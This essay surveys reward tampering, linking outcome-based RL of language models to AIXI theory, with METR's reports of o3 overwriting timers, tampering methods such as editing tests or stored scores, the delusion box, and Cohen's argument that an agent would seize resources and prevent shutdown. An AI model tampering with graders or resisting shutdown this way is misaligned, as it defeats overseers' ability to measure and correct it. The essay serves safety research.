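# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning revive the reward-tampering problem of idealized agents?

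## Rewards, graders and the turn to outcome-based training

Reward tampering is a failure in which an artificial agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces the reward, instead of doing the task its designers set. Its older name, wireheading, refers to 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain pressed a button for the stimulation and went without eating. Between about 2005 and 2022, a small group of theorists argued that an ideal reward-maximizing agent would do much the same if it could. Their standard model was AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody can build, and for years the argument applied to few real systems.

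Since 2024 AI developers have trained language models at large scale by a method that superficially resembles the one the theorists had in mind. The model works on a task, a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever the model did when the score was high. The models can often read parts of the scoring program and can sometimes change them. This has revived the question of whether the theory of idealized agents can help us understand these systems. Some researchers are working on the assumption that it can. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit with AIXI's inventor Marcus Hutter as research director, aims to apply safety ideas from AIXI to agents built on language models.

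### Training by reward and aiming at reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and its actions are scored with a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The actions that share one reward make up an episode. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, and the actions are the pieces of text it writes, including commands that run a program or edit a file. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the result of the whole attempt, such as whether the tests pass.

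Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one coding problem and three of them pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.375. In the simplest version of the usual algorithm, each attempt then changes the network's weights in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(attempt),

where R is the attempt's score, b is the average, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that makes this attempt more probable. A passing attempt gets a multiplier of +0.625, a failing one −0.375. The update strengthens everything in a passing attempt together: the good idea, the lucky guess, the habit of opening the test file first.

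In this formula, R only multiplies a change made to the network after the attempt is over. The formula does not require the network to receive R as an input or to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

Two models trained this way could choose their actions for different reasons. One might choose actions it expects to produce working code, and the other actions it expects to produce a high score. As long as working code and high scores go together, the two models behave the same way and receive the same reward. They behave differently only when a high score is available without working code, and training then favours the model that takes it. A model is a reward-seeker if its behaviour depends, for whatever reason, on what it believes its grader rewards. Training by reward may or may not produce such a model.

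The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between agents that maximize reward and agents that were trained with it. The standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", which is easy to read as a description of what the trained agent wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an "RL agent" in a footnote as any agent that optimizes a reward signal. AIXI is one by definition. Other writers use the term for anything trained by reinforcement learning, whatever it turns out to aim at. A theorem about reward-maximizers therefore applies to reward-trained models only if training produces maximizers or something near enough to them, and much of the present dispute is about whether it does.

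### The reward process in one coding task

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, the number used to train the agent. The reward process produces that number from the state of the world. Its parts can be seen in an ordinary coding task, where a model receives a folder containing a slow function and is told to make the function faster without changing its output.

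1. **Files.** The model reads and edits the code. At the end of the episode the folder is in some state.
2. **Tests and clock.** The grader runs the function on a set of inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones, and measures the running time.
3. **Grader code.** A script turns these readings into a number: zero if any test fails, otherwise the speed-up over the old version.
4. **Stored score.** The script writes the number to a file or sends it to the training system.
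5. **Weight update.** The training system reads the number and changes the network.

The designers want a faster function, but training changes the network based on the number in stage 4. Each stage before the update can introduce a mismatch between that number and the function's actual speed, and a model can exploit these stages in quite different ways.

The model might hard-code the answers by writing a function that recognises the test inputs and very quickly returns the expected outputs from a list. It has edited only the files it was supposed to edit. The tests run as written, and the clock and the script work correctly, but the tests check too little. This is specification gaming, which DeepMind (2020) described as exploiting a loophole in the specification at the expense of the intended outcome. DeepMind attributed such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to a fault in the learning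 algorithm.

The model can also open the test file and change the expected outputs to whatever its own broken function returns. This is tampering on the account of Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent tampers when it influences the reward function by violating a condition the user relies on, such as the agent leaving the reward function's source code alone. The edit increases the model's reward only if the grader runs the edited file rather than a clean set of tests kept elsewhere.

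Changing the stored score is the clearest case of reward tampering, and the closest a language model comes to the rat stimulating its own brain through an electrode. For example, the script records a score of 1.3 and the model replaces it with a million.

Overwriting the timer is harder to classify. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, lists it in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) among the ways OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. If the grader's timer is an instrument, like a robot's camera, then the model falsified the information the grader receives. If the timing call is a line of the grader's own program, then the model changed how the grader computes the score. Everitt and colleagues count both as tampering, the first with the reward function's input and the second with the function itself, so the choice between these readings doesn't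 affect whether the model tampered.

The line between specification gaming and reward tampering is thin in two of METR's examples. In the first, the model was asked for a low running time and kept the timer from measuring time correctly. If tampering means interfering with the reward process, this is better classed as tampering, because the designer relied on the timer to keep time. It also closely resembles specification gaming, because "running time" in practice meant the timer's reading, and the model got a low reading by a route nobody intended. The second example is harder to classify. A graphics chip works in the background, so a program has to wait for the chip to finish before it stops the timer. Code in o3's solution switched off that wait, so the timer kept perfect time but stopped before the work was done.

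### One name for two problems

Most published accounts call all four of these acts "reward hacking". The broad use goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which applied the term to cases where an objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The paper presented reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot may close its eyes if it earns reward for seeing no mess, or pour bleach down the drain if its designers measure its work by the cleaning supplies it uses.

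Amodei and colleagues put what they called environmental embedding under the same heading. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, has to exist physically, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could alter that hardware to give itself points. They thought this form was especially hard to avoid.

The term "reward hacking" covers both exploiting a flawed measure of success and tampering with the mechanism that delivers reward. Having one term for both was convenient for engineers worried about any gap between score and intent. It has since become less convenient, because a reader can take many cases of exploitation, such as a cleaning robot pouring bleach down the drain to raise its score, as proof that agents are trying to tamper with the reward mechanism.

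Later writers have split the term by where the problem occurs, what the model aims at, or the setting. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as improper influence on the reward process, which excludes gaming a reward function that stays intact. Alex Turner (TurnTrout) distinguishes what he calls reward optimization, an attempt to raise the numerical signal for its own sake, from finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coded test answers. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates exploiting a faulty reward function during training from cheating on a task given in a prompt.

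These divisions are independent of each other. A model may edit a test to make the task look finished, with no thought of reward. That is tampering because of where the model acts, but it isn't reward optimization because the model isn't aiming for reward. A model may also care only about reward and earn it by writing excellent code, which involves no tampering. TurnTrout grants that reward optimization includes such innocent-looking behaviour, and that nobody knows how to test for it reliably, since different motives can produce the same act.

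How to interpret evidence of cheating depends on the setting in which it occurred. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's evaluations, so o3 could not have gained any by overwriting a timer in one of them. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept the habit. That is plausible, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests other explanations. For example, training with a perfectly sound reward might instil a persistence that later leads the model to cheat.

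### AIXI and the years when it seemed beside the point

At each step, AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, those that a shorter program can express, and drops any that its experience contradicts. Then it takes the action with the highest total reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. No computer could carry this out, but theorists use AIXI to study what practical methods would approach if computing power were unlimited.

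The idealized agent AIXI receives reward as part of what it perceives, and it maximizes that input by definition rather than as a result of training. Such an agent might therefore take control of its reward channel once it understood how the channel worked, and theorists have made this suspicion precise.

There was little reason to suspect language models of reward tampering, because most of their training was prediction. The network learns to predict what comes next in existing text. It takes no actions that could alter the text, and there is no grader to tamper with. According to Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), every laboratory at the start of 2025 followed this pretraining with finetuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning from human feedback.

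That last stage does have a reward. Developers collect human judgments of which answer is better, train a second network to predict those judgments, and use its output as the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the objective as that score minus a penalty for diverging from a reference model. Typically, an episode was a single reply, and the grader ran on a machine the reply could not affect. Models learned to flatter and to pad their answers, which were real faults, but they did not tamper with the grader.

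Everitt and colleagues wrote that reward tampering can occur when an agent acts in the same environment where its reward is computed. A chatbot in preference training mostly did not act in that environment, unless flattering the human raters counts as altering the grader. Academic fashion also played a part. AIXI Labs complains that in recent decades universities have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the field AIXI comes from.

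### What changed from late 2024

The source of the reward changed first. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, became skilled at long reasoning through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program compares the final answer with the known one or runs tests, so the reward doesn't require a model of human preferences. Karpathy called this training from verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" of 2025. Raschka (2025) writes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer followed R1 with a reasoning model of its own.

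The amount of training also grew. Karpathy describes the earlier finetuning stages as thin. He says the new stage gave so much capability for its cost that laboratories gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining, and models of similar size went through much longer reinforcement learning. He thought such long runs were possible because the reward functions were objective and "non-gameable". Wang and colleagues reject that assumption because a verifier checks something narrow, which an optimizer can satisfy without doing what the designers wanted. Their argument is stronger. A unit test is objective in that it returns the same verdict every time, but it also passes hard-coded answers.

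Training episodes then grew longer. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a move from fixed datasets to agents that act in an environment while a verifier scores the whole sequence of actions. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a taxonomy of such environments, gives the example of a fifty-step office workflow. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build environments for them. The interviewees reported that mathematics and coding came first and that the growth is now in work such as navigating sales software, filing reports and handling spreadsheets.

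The most important change for the theory of tampering, though, is that these environments often contain parts of their own grading. A coding agent needs a command line, the source files and some way to run tests. The tests it runs while working may be the ones that later decide its score, and hiding them all would remove feedback that makes the task learnable. In some of METR's evaluation tasks, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which METR suspects is one reason it cheated more on those. Wang and colleagues now treat "environment-level" exploitation as a separate class, and list test rewriting and reward tampering as typical patterns and agentic coding as a typical setting. Epoch AI's interviewees said that resistance to reward hacking is a key mark of a good environment and takes many rounds of revision to achieve.

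The condition that Everitt and colleagues set is therefore now partly met, because the agent acts where some of its reward is computed. The stored score and the weight update are normally on other machines, and the update happens after the episode ends. One commenter replying to the announcement of AIXI Labs described current practice as pretraining plus episodic reinforcement learning "with a relatively secure reward channel". That is probably fair for the last two stages of the coding example, but the tests and the timer are much more exposed.

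## What the theory of idealized agents says about reward tampering

A coding model that can edit its tests or its timer can change part of its own reward process. Whether it does so depends on how it chooses its actions. Theorists first worked out how for agents that choose every action by a formula.

### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, a, and the environment returns an observation, o, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The history, h, is the full record of actions and observations so far. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the decision rule for agents of this type in three lines:

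chosen action = argmax_a v(ha)

v(ha) = Σ_o ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + max_a v(ha)

Here ha is the history h followed by the action a, hao is ha followed by the observation o, and v is the value of a history. In the top line, the agent takes the action with the highest value, which is what "argmax" picks out. The middle line gives the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could result, with each observation weighted by ρ(o | ha), the probability the agent assigns to it. In the bottom line, the value of a history is its immediate worth, u(h), plus the value of the best action available next. Calculating that next value means applying the middle line again, and so on into the future.

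The factor w(t, |h|) stops this from going on forever. Here t is the present step and |h| is the length of the imagined history. The factor is 1 for histories that end within m steps of the present and 0 for longer ones, so the agent plans m steps ahead and ignores anything later.

AIXI is the version of this general scheme in which the worth u(h) is the latest reward and the probabilities ρ come from AIXI's computable hypotheses, each written as a program. A program q that is |q| bits long has weight 2^(−|q|). Among the programs that still fit the history, the probability of an observation is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs predicting it. If only two programs were left, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and they predicted different observations, AIXI would give those observations probabilities of 80% and 20%, because the shorter program has four times the weight.

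The programs simulate whole worlds, but u depends only on the reward that reaches the agent. If an action makes that reward 1 at every step from now on, AIXI has the same reason to take it whether or not the task gets done.

According to a LessWrong wiki entry (Dixon-Luinenburg, 2020), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list around 2005 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

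### The delusion box

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment from the outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it as the model of an agent outside its environment, in contrast to one that is part of its world and faces dangers from within. Ring and Orseau wanted a more realistic setting and began with the agent's inputs. In their model, every observation reaches the agent through a "delusion box", which the agent can program.

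The agent observes o = d(oₑ), where oₑ is what the inner environment sends and d is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. At first d passes everything through unchanged. The box represents any way an agent could control its own inputs, including reprogramming the hardware that gives out its reward.

A reward-maximizing agent can write a program that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation alone. To show when it would do so, Ring and Orseau compare two values. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, because it yields 1 whenever the box exists. Leaving it alone is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

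P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, that threshold is about 0.71.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments", and Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), notes that these are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also assume the agent has already explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as the argument requires.

They then give the same box to agents that maximize something other than reward. A goal-seeking agent gets utility when its observations show that it has reached a goal. It programs the box to display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success, provided this is quicker than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility by correctly predicting its next input, so it programs the box to show inputs that are easy to predict.

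Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and it learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), this argument holds only if the box cannot produce truly random observations and the outside world remains unpredictable to the agent. A box that could generate pure noise would keep giving the agent observations it could not predict.

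Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward does not necessarily avoid the problem. The goal-seeking agent's designers defined its goal in terms of observations, and it fails in the same way.

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reward-maximizer with a delusion box already receives the maximum reward at every step, so the only thing it can lose is the ability to keep the box running. They argue that the optimal reward-maximizing agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code. Unlike the wireheaded rats, which went without eating, an ideal agent in their position would make sure that it ate. Ring and Orseau show this for a special case, where the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, and the agent still sees the world accurately while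 it fakes its reward.

### Paths from an action to the reward

The delusion box changes the inputs the agent receives. In the coding example, a model could also leave the readings intact and change the script that turns them into a score. Everitt and colleagues analyse the two kinds of tampering separately because they need different remedies.

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decisions, facts about the world and rewards, and arrows for the ways one can affect another. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.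 They therefore claim only that a standard reward-maximizing agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. Their claims about safe designs are definite because the absence of a path rules the goal out.

Take reward function tampering first. They write the observed reward at time t as

R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t),

where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the set of parameters of the reward function as it is actually implemented at that moment. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path action → state → reward. But if the agent can change the parameters, there is a second path, action → parameters → reward.

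Their example is a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. Stepping on a tile where a user stands corrects the reward function. Two other tiles hold the reward parameters for rocks and diamonds, and each parameter switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. An optimal reward-maximizer sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It still does some useful work, because the tampering only changed which objects it is rewarded for collecting.

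Stepping on those tiles counts as tampering only because the designers treat them as part of the reward function and rely on the agent to leave them alone. Everitt and colleagues say that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, which includes states, actions and rewards but not the designers' assumptions, cannot identify tampering.

The second kind is tampering with the reward function's input. The function computes reward from observations, and the agent can change how those observations relate to the world. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles and can collect fake diamonds, which act like pictures taped to the camera lens. It covers its whole view with fakes and walks to the goal area, where the unaltered reward function counts four diamonds.

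The incentive to falsify the reward function's observations is limited when the agent and the reward function share a camera, because the agent needs accurate observations to act well. This limit disappears when the reward function has its own sensors, since the agent can then feed it false readings while keeping its own observations accurate. Graders of coding tasks commonly take their own readings, so they are closer to the separate-sensor case.

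Everitt and colleagues model an agent that learns while it acts in the world, and they leave the details of training in separate phases to later work.

### The box and the camera

A theory of reward tampering has to explain why an agent that has earned every past reward by doing its task would look for another source. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already found one, and the causal diagrams show only where an agent could gain by tampering. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to supply the missing explanation in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). Cohen and Hutter summarised the argument for The Decoder, and Cohen went through its six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

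Their example begins with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. No real designer could have such a box, but assuming one sets aside the problem of measuring what people care about, so a badly chosen measure cannot explain whatever goes wrong.

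After some time, two models of the world fit the agent's long record of rewards equally well. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the proximal model it equals the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and from then on the agent maximizes the number the camera records.

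The argument needs four assumptions to get this far.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty rounds of each. To do really well it must use the first few rounds to work out what earns points, and he thinks some valuable real-world work is like this. For narrow tasks, he grants, an agent could probably do well without any such reasoning.

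2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth paying for. If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than its rival and only five rewards remain, it should not bother with a test. If both are plausible and a test is cheap, it should.

3. The agent does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model. Cohen thinks this assumption would fail for a chess program. "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer on it and a way to interfere with that computer. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model at little extra cost.

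4. Experiments are cheap. A brilliant agent with a wide choice of actions can usually find one that costs little.

The third assumption looks like the easiest to attack by training. One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to signal this, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits all the observations. He allowed that enough such complications might make the agent disregard the proximal model, and said he would like to see people investigate this.

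### How far ahead a test has to pay off

How cheap a test is depends on how far ahead the agent plans. A constructed example, with invented numbers, makes the relation exact.

Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step and successful tampering earns 1. The agent can spend one step testing whether tampering works. With probability p it does, and the agent earns 1 on that step and on every later one. Otherwise the test step earns nothing and the agent returns to honest work. Over a horizon of n steps the expected totals are

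honest work: 0.6n

testing: p · n + (1 − p) · 0.6(n − 1)

The second total is larger when

n > 1.5(1 − p) / p.

If the agent thinks tampering has a 50% chance of working, testing it is worthwhile when the horizon is at least 2 steps. The minimum horizon rises to 14 steps at p = 0.1 and 149 steps at p = 0.01. An agent that plans 149 steps ahead should therefore test an idea it considers 99% likely to be wrong, because a failed test uses up only one step, while the gain from a successful one continues to the horizon.

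The result changes if a failed test gets the agent shut down, so that it earns no reward afterwards. Testing is then worth p · n against 0.6n for honest work, so it is the better choice only when p is above 0.6, whatever the horizon. Longer planning therefore makes an agent more willing to test for tampering only if it can keep earning reward after a failed test.

### From the camera to control of resources

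Shutdown also makes the rest of the 2022 argument drastic. Cohen expects people to object when an agent puts paper in front of its camera, and to switch the agent off. An agent that maximizes the number the camera reads over the long term therefore has to prevent anyone from interfering. The fifth assumption is that, with a wide enough range of actions, there is some way to gain enough power to do this. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents, including humans, in any contest that can be won.

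Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as competing with humans for energy, some of which humans need to grow food. The agent can always do a little more to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. If it can raise the probability of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it will do so, because its objective doesn't penalize using energy.

The interviewers objected that it would be easier for the agent to alter the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen agreed that it might, but argued that it would gain very little unless it also secured the computer, since people could switch it off the next day. The agent would therefore act like Ring and Orseau's survival agent, although Cohen's argument is different. Cohen also rejected using other advanced agents as guards, because they would face the same incentive and the most capable agent could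 offer them full reward forever in return for staying out of the way.

The argument applies only to very capable agents. Cohen was doubtful when asked whether weaker agents might do smaller amounts of damage in the same way, because people would switch off an agent that cannot take over if it did anything that looked bad. His argument therefore doesn't imply small acts of tampering that people would notice and punish, though the first version of the calculation above does, because there a failed attempt uses up one step and nobody reacts.

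### Judging plans by the current reward function

Some of the remedies the same theorists proposed change what the agent maximizes. Suppose an agent considers editing its reward function so that everything scores 1. A standard agent values the future by the reward function that will be in place at the time, so it rates the edit highly. Under what Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization, the agent values the future by the function it has now, so a future in which it has stopped doing its task is worth little, however high the edited function would score it. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for programs able to rewrite any part of their own code. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, presents it for a general audience.

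At step k, the agent replaces the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps with the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). Every term now uses the parameters from step k, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing the parameters later.

The agent can still gain indirectly by protecting its reward function, because if someone changes the function, the agent will later act worse by the standard of its current one. An agent that takes this into account tries to preserve its current reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it avoids the user, so nobody corrects the mistake and it collects rocks indefinitely. It therefore has an incentive to stop its designers from fixing its reward function, which is a form of tampering, even though it has no incentive to rewrite the function itself.

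The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions, even though that function may change. This agent has no reason to cause a change or to prevent one. It walks past the user in the course of its work, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that it has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, given two assumptions. The function must be "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not future reward parameters. Privacy could fail if, for example, an agent could win others' trust by visibly changing its own reward function. A drawback of the agent's indifference is that it will not protect its reward function from accidents.

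None of this prevents the agent from taping fake diamonds to its lens, since that doesn't change the reward function. To address such input tampering, Everitt and colleagues develop a proposal of Hibbard's, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just taped a picture to its lens has the information to tell that the picture is not a diamond. If the reward function is fixed and the world-model is private, an agent that plans as if its current world-model would stay in place has no incentive to corrupt that model.

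The scheme depends on the reward function interpreting those beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets them, the agent can look for beliefs that happen to score well. The agent's observations must also reveal something about progress on the task, or its beliefs will contain no information about it. Everitt and colleagues think that the two remedies together remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering under reasonable assumptions. They leave open how to write a good reward function, so an agent built this way could still hard-code the answers to a weak set of tests.

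### Treating reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) changes the role of reward. Its agent assumes that an unknown utility function, u, gives the true worth of each state of the world, and it treats rewards as evidence about u. Rewards reach the agent through a delusion function like Ring and Orseau's box, so the agent can corrupt them.

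Learning from reward in this way does not remove the problem on its own. In one of their examples, a chess agent can bring about either a neutral position, which it values at 0, or a loss. It assigns probability 2/3 to a loss being worth −1 and 1/3 to a loss being worth +1. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1, which manufactures evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy. Only the second hypothesis is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent concludes that losing is good and that it has achieved a utility of 1.

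Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent keeps two probabilities for each possible reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true worth of the state, given its current beliefs about u. The agent may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every reward in every state the action could lead to. After a loss with a rigged sensor, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so the agent may not choose that plan.

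For the permitted actions, they prove that the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s).

B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and C(u) is the probability of utility function u before the reward arrives. The reward r no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3 and the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent avoids losing.

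They also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensor settings. The ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, which under most simulation settings led only to states with an accurate sensor.

This approach is attractive because the designers do not have to list the ways an agent could tamper. But they must supply beliefs C that agree with B whenever the sensor reports the true reward, and Everitt and Hutter had only tentative ideas for doing so. The theorem covers an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward; Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later. The approach also removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent might still end up with a faulty sensor by accident. In the neutral position, where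 the true reward is 0, a sensor stuck on 0 passes the check.

A further gap, which bears directly on the 2022 argument, is that some utility functions favor self-delusion, as Everitt and Hutter observe. For example, a function might agree with the true one while the sensor is accurate but assign maximum utility to any state in which the sensor always reports 1. This is Cohen's proximal model in another form, and no amount of accurate reward could rule it out. The agent is safe from it only if the designers exclude such functions from the start, so they have to settle in advance a question that Cohen's agent answers by experiment, using a piece of paper. Everitt and Hutter list the choice of suitable functions among their open questions.

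### Pessimism

Cohen's own remedies leave the agent maximizing reward but drop other assumptions of his argument. One drops the assumption that the agent weighs risks in the usual way. A pessimistic agent considers a set of the most plausible world-models that fit its past observations. It judges each plan by the model in the set on which that plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the best worst case.

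In the constructed example above, such an agent would never run the test if its set of models included one on which tampering fails. On that model, testing earns 0.6(n − 1), while honest work earns 0.6n. Neither the horizon nor the value of p matters, because the agent does not average over its models.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that if the agent includes enough hypotheses, some model will predict a poor reward for any novel course of action, so the agent will stick to what it knows. He and Hutter had worked this out formally for a highly idealized learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Seizing control of the camera is novel, so the agent avoids it even if nobody has described the danger in advance. But a brilliant solution to the task may also be novel, and the agent has the same reason to avoid it. At the time of the interview, Cohen was also stuck on making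 a version of the method run efficiently.

### The boxed myopic agent

The other remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent plans and what it can affect. A myopic agent maximizes reward only over a short period. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent would try to take over the world if it cared only about the next hour. But someone has to measure the hour, and an agent that could break the clock within an hour and a half might find that worthwhile. The safe length of an episode therefore depends on how long the agent would need to interfere with whatever ends the episode.

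His design therefore adds a physical enclosure that holds the agent and a human operator. The agent can only display text to the operator, who asks questions and gives rewards. The episode ends before the operator leaves, or earlier if a detector finds that information may be leaking out. Anything the agent might arrange in the outside world would therefore happen too late to affect its reward. The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, even though it maximizes only the current episode's reward.

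*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives the formal version, called BoMAI. The paper takes its main ideas from AIXI, which it says cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks because of its "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". BoMAI's algorithm is well defined but needs far too much computation to run. The paper argues that BoMAI is generally intelligent and that it becomes unambitious, meaning it does not seek power in the outside world. This result is about the long run, so it gives no guarantee for the first episodes. It also depends on engineers building an enclosure that contains the agent's influence during an episode.

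Even in a perfect enclosure, the agent could tamper with its reward by manipulating the operator into rewarding false answers, and Cohen accepts that it might. He calls this bad but not a disaster, because the damage would be limited to one person's mind and the designers could keep adjusting the system until its answers improved.

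## The case that the old analyses apply again

The agents in these proofs maximize reward because a formula defines them that way. Some of the same theorists now think that practical systems are approaching the formula. AIXI Labs, founded in 2026, has a core team of Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. In its founding announcement, it says it believes that "long-horizon continual RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI" as they become more powerful. A long-horizon agent plans far ahead, and a continual agent keeps learning while it works.

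The announcement also says that this claim "needs to be made more rigorous". The group is unsure what path the convergence would take and how close to AIXI it would get. It also doesn't know how best to model an agent that is part of its environment and reasons about itself as it improves, or how limits on computing power and model size affect an agent's preference for simple hypotheses.

Wyeth provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance", that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. An agent that disables its own correction has made a mistake nobody can undo, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake and so can safely learn by trying everything. For AIXI Labs, the central question is how to teach an agent to act competently and somewhat autonomously without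 corrupting the teaching, and that question can't be posed in a model without irreversible mistakes. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of forum posts, similarly proposes to state AIXI's known defects rigorously within the theory, in the expectation that many can be repaired there or won't arise in practice.

The modest stance is easier to defend than convergence, because AIXI could be the right model for studying reward tampering even if no language model ever tampered. But the stance doesn't support predictions about what trained systems will do, which require the convergence claim or something like it. One commenter on the announcement doubted that claim because developers use reward as a signal to shape behaviour, and AIXI's mathematics doesn't include this use.

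### Evidence for the predictive half

AIXI combines a method of prediction, Solomonoff induction, with a rule for choosing actions. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length. Before language models reached their present success, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter had already called undiscovered tractable approximations of it "likely feasible". In the discussion below the announcement of AIXI Labs, one of its members wrote that language models are now the best known approximation of AIXI.

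Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the fullest argument for this half in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They ask the reader to guess a function on the numbers 0 to 18 that returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would expect it to return 0 for 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer, so the data alone don't favour any answer. Any learner that does better than chance must start with a bias, and it cannot have learned that bias from experience, because the same counting argument applies to learning how to learn.

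They propose a bias towards short programs that can draw on everything the learner already has access to. They prove that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can beat one with this bias only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains extra information about the data. If good general predictors have to look roughly like this, language models should too, since they are good general predictors.

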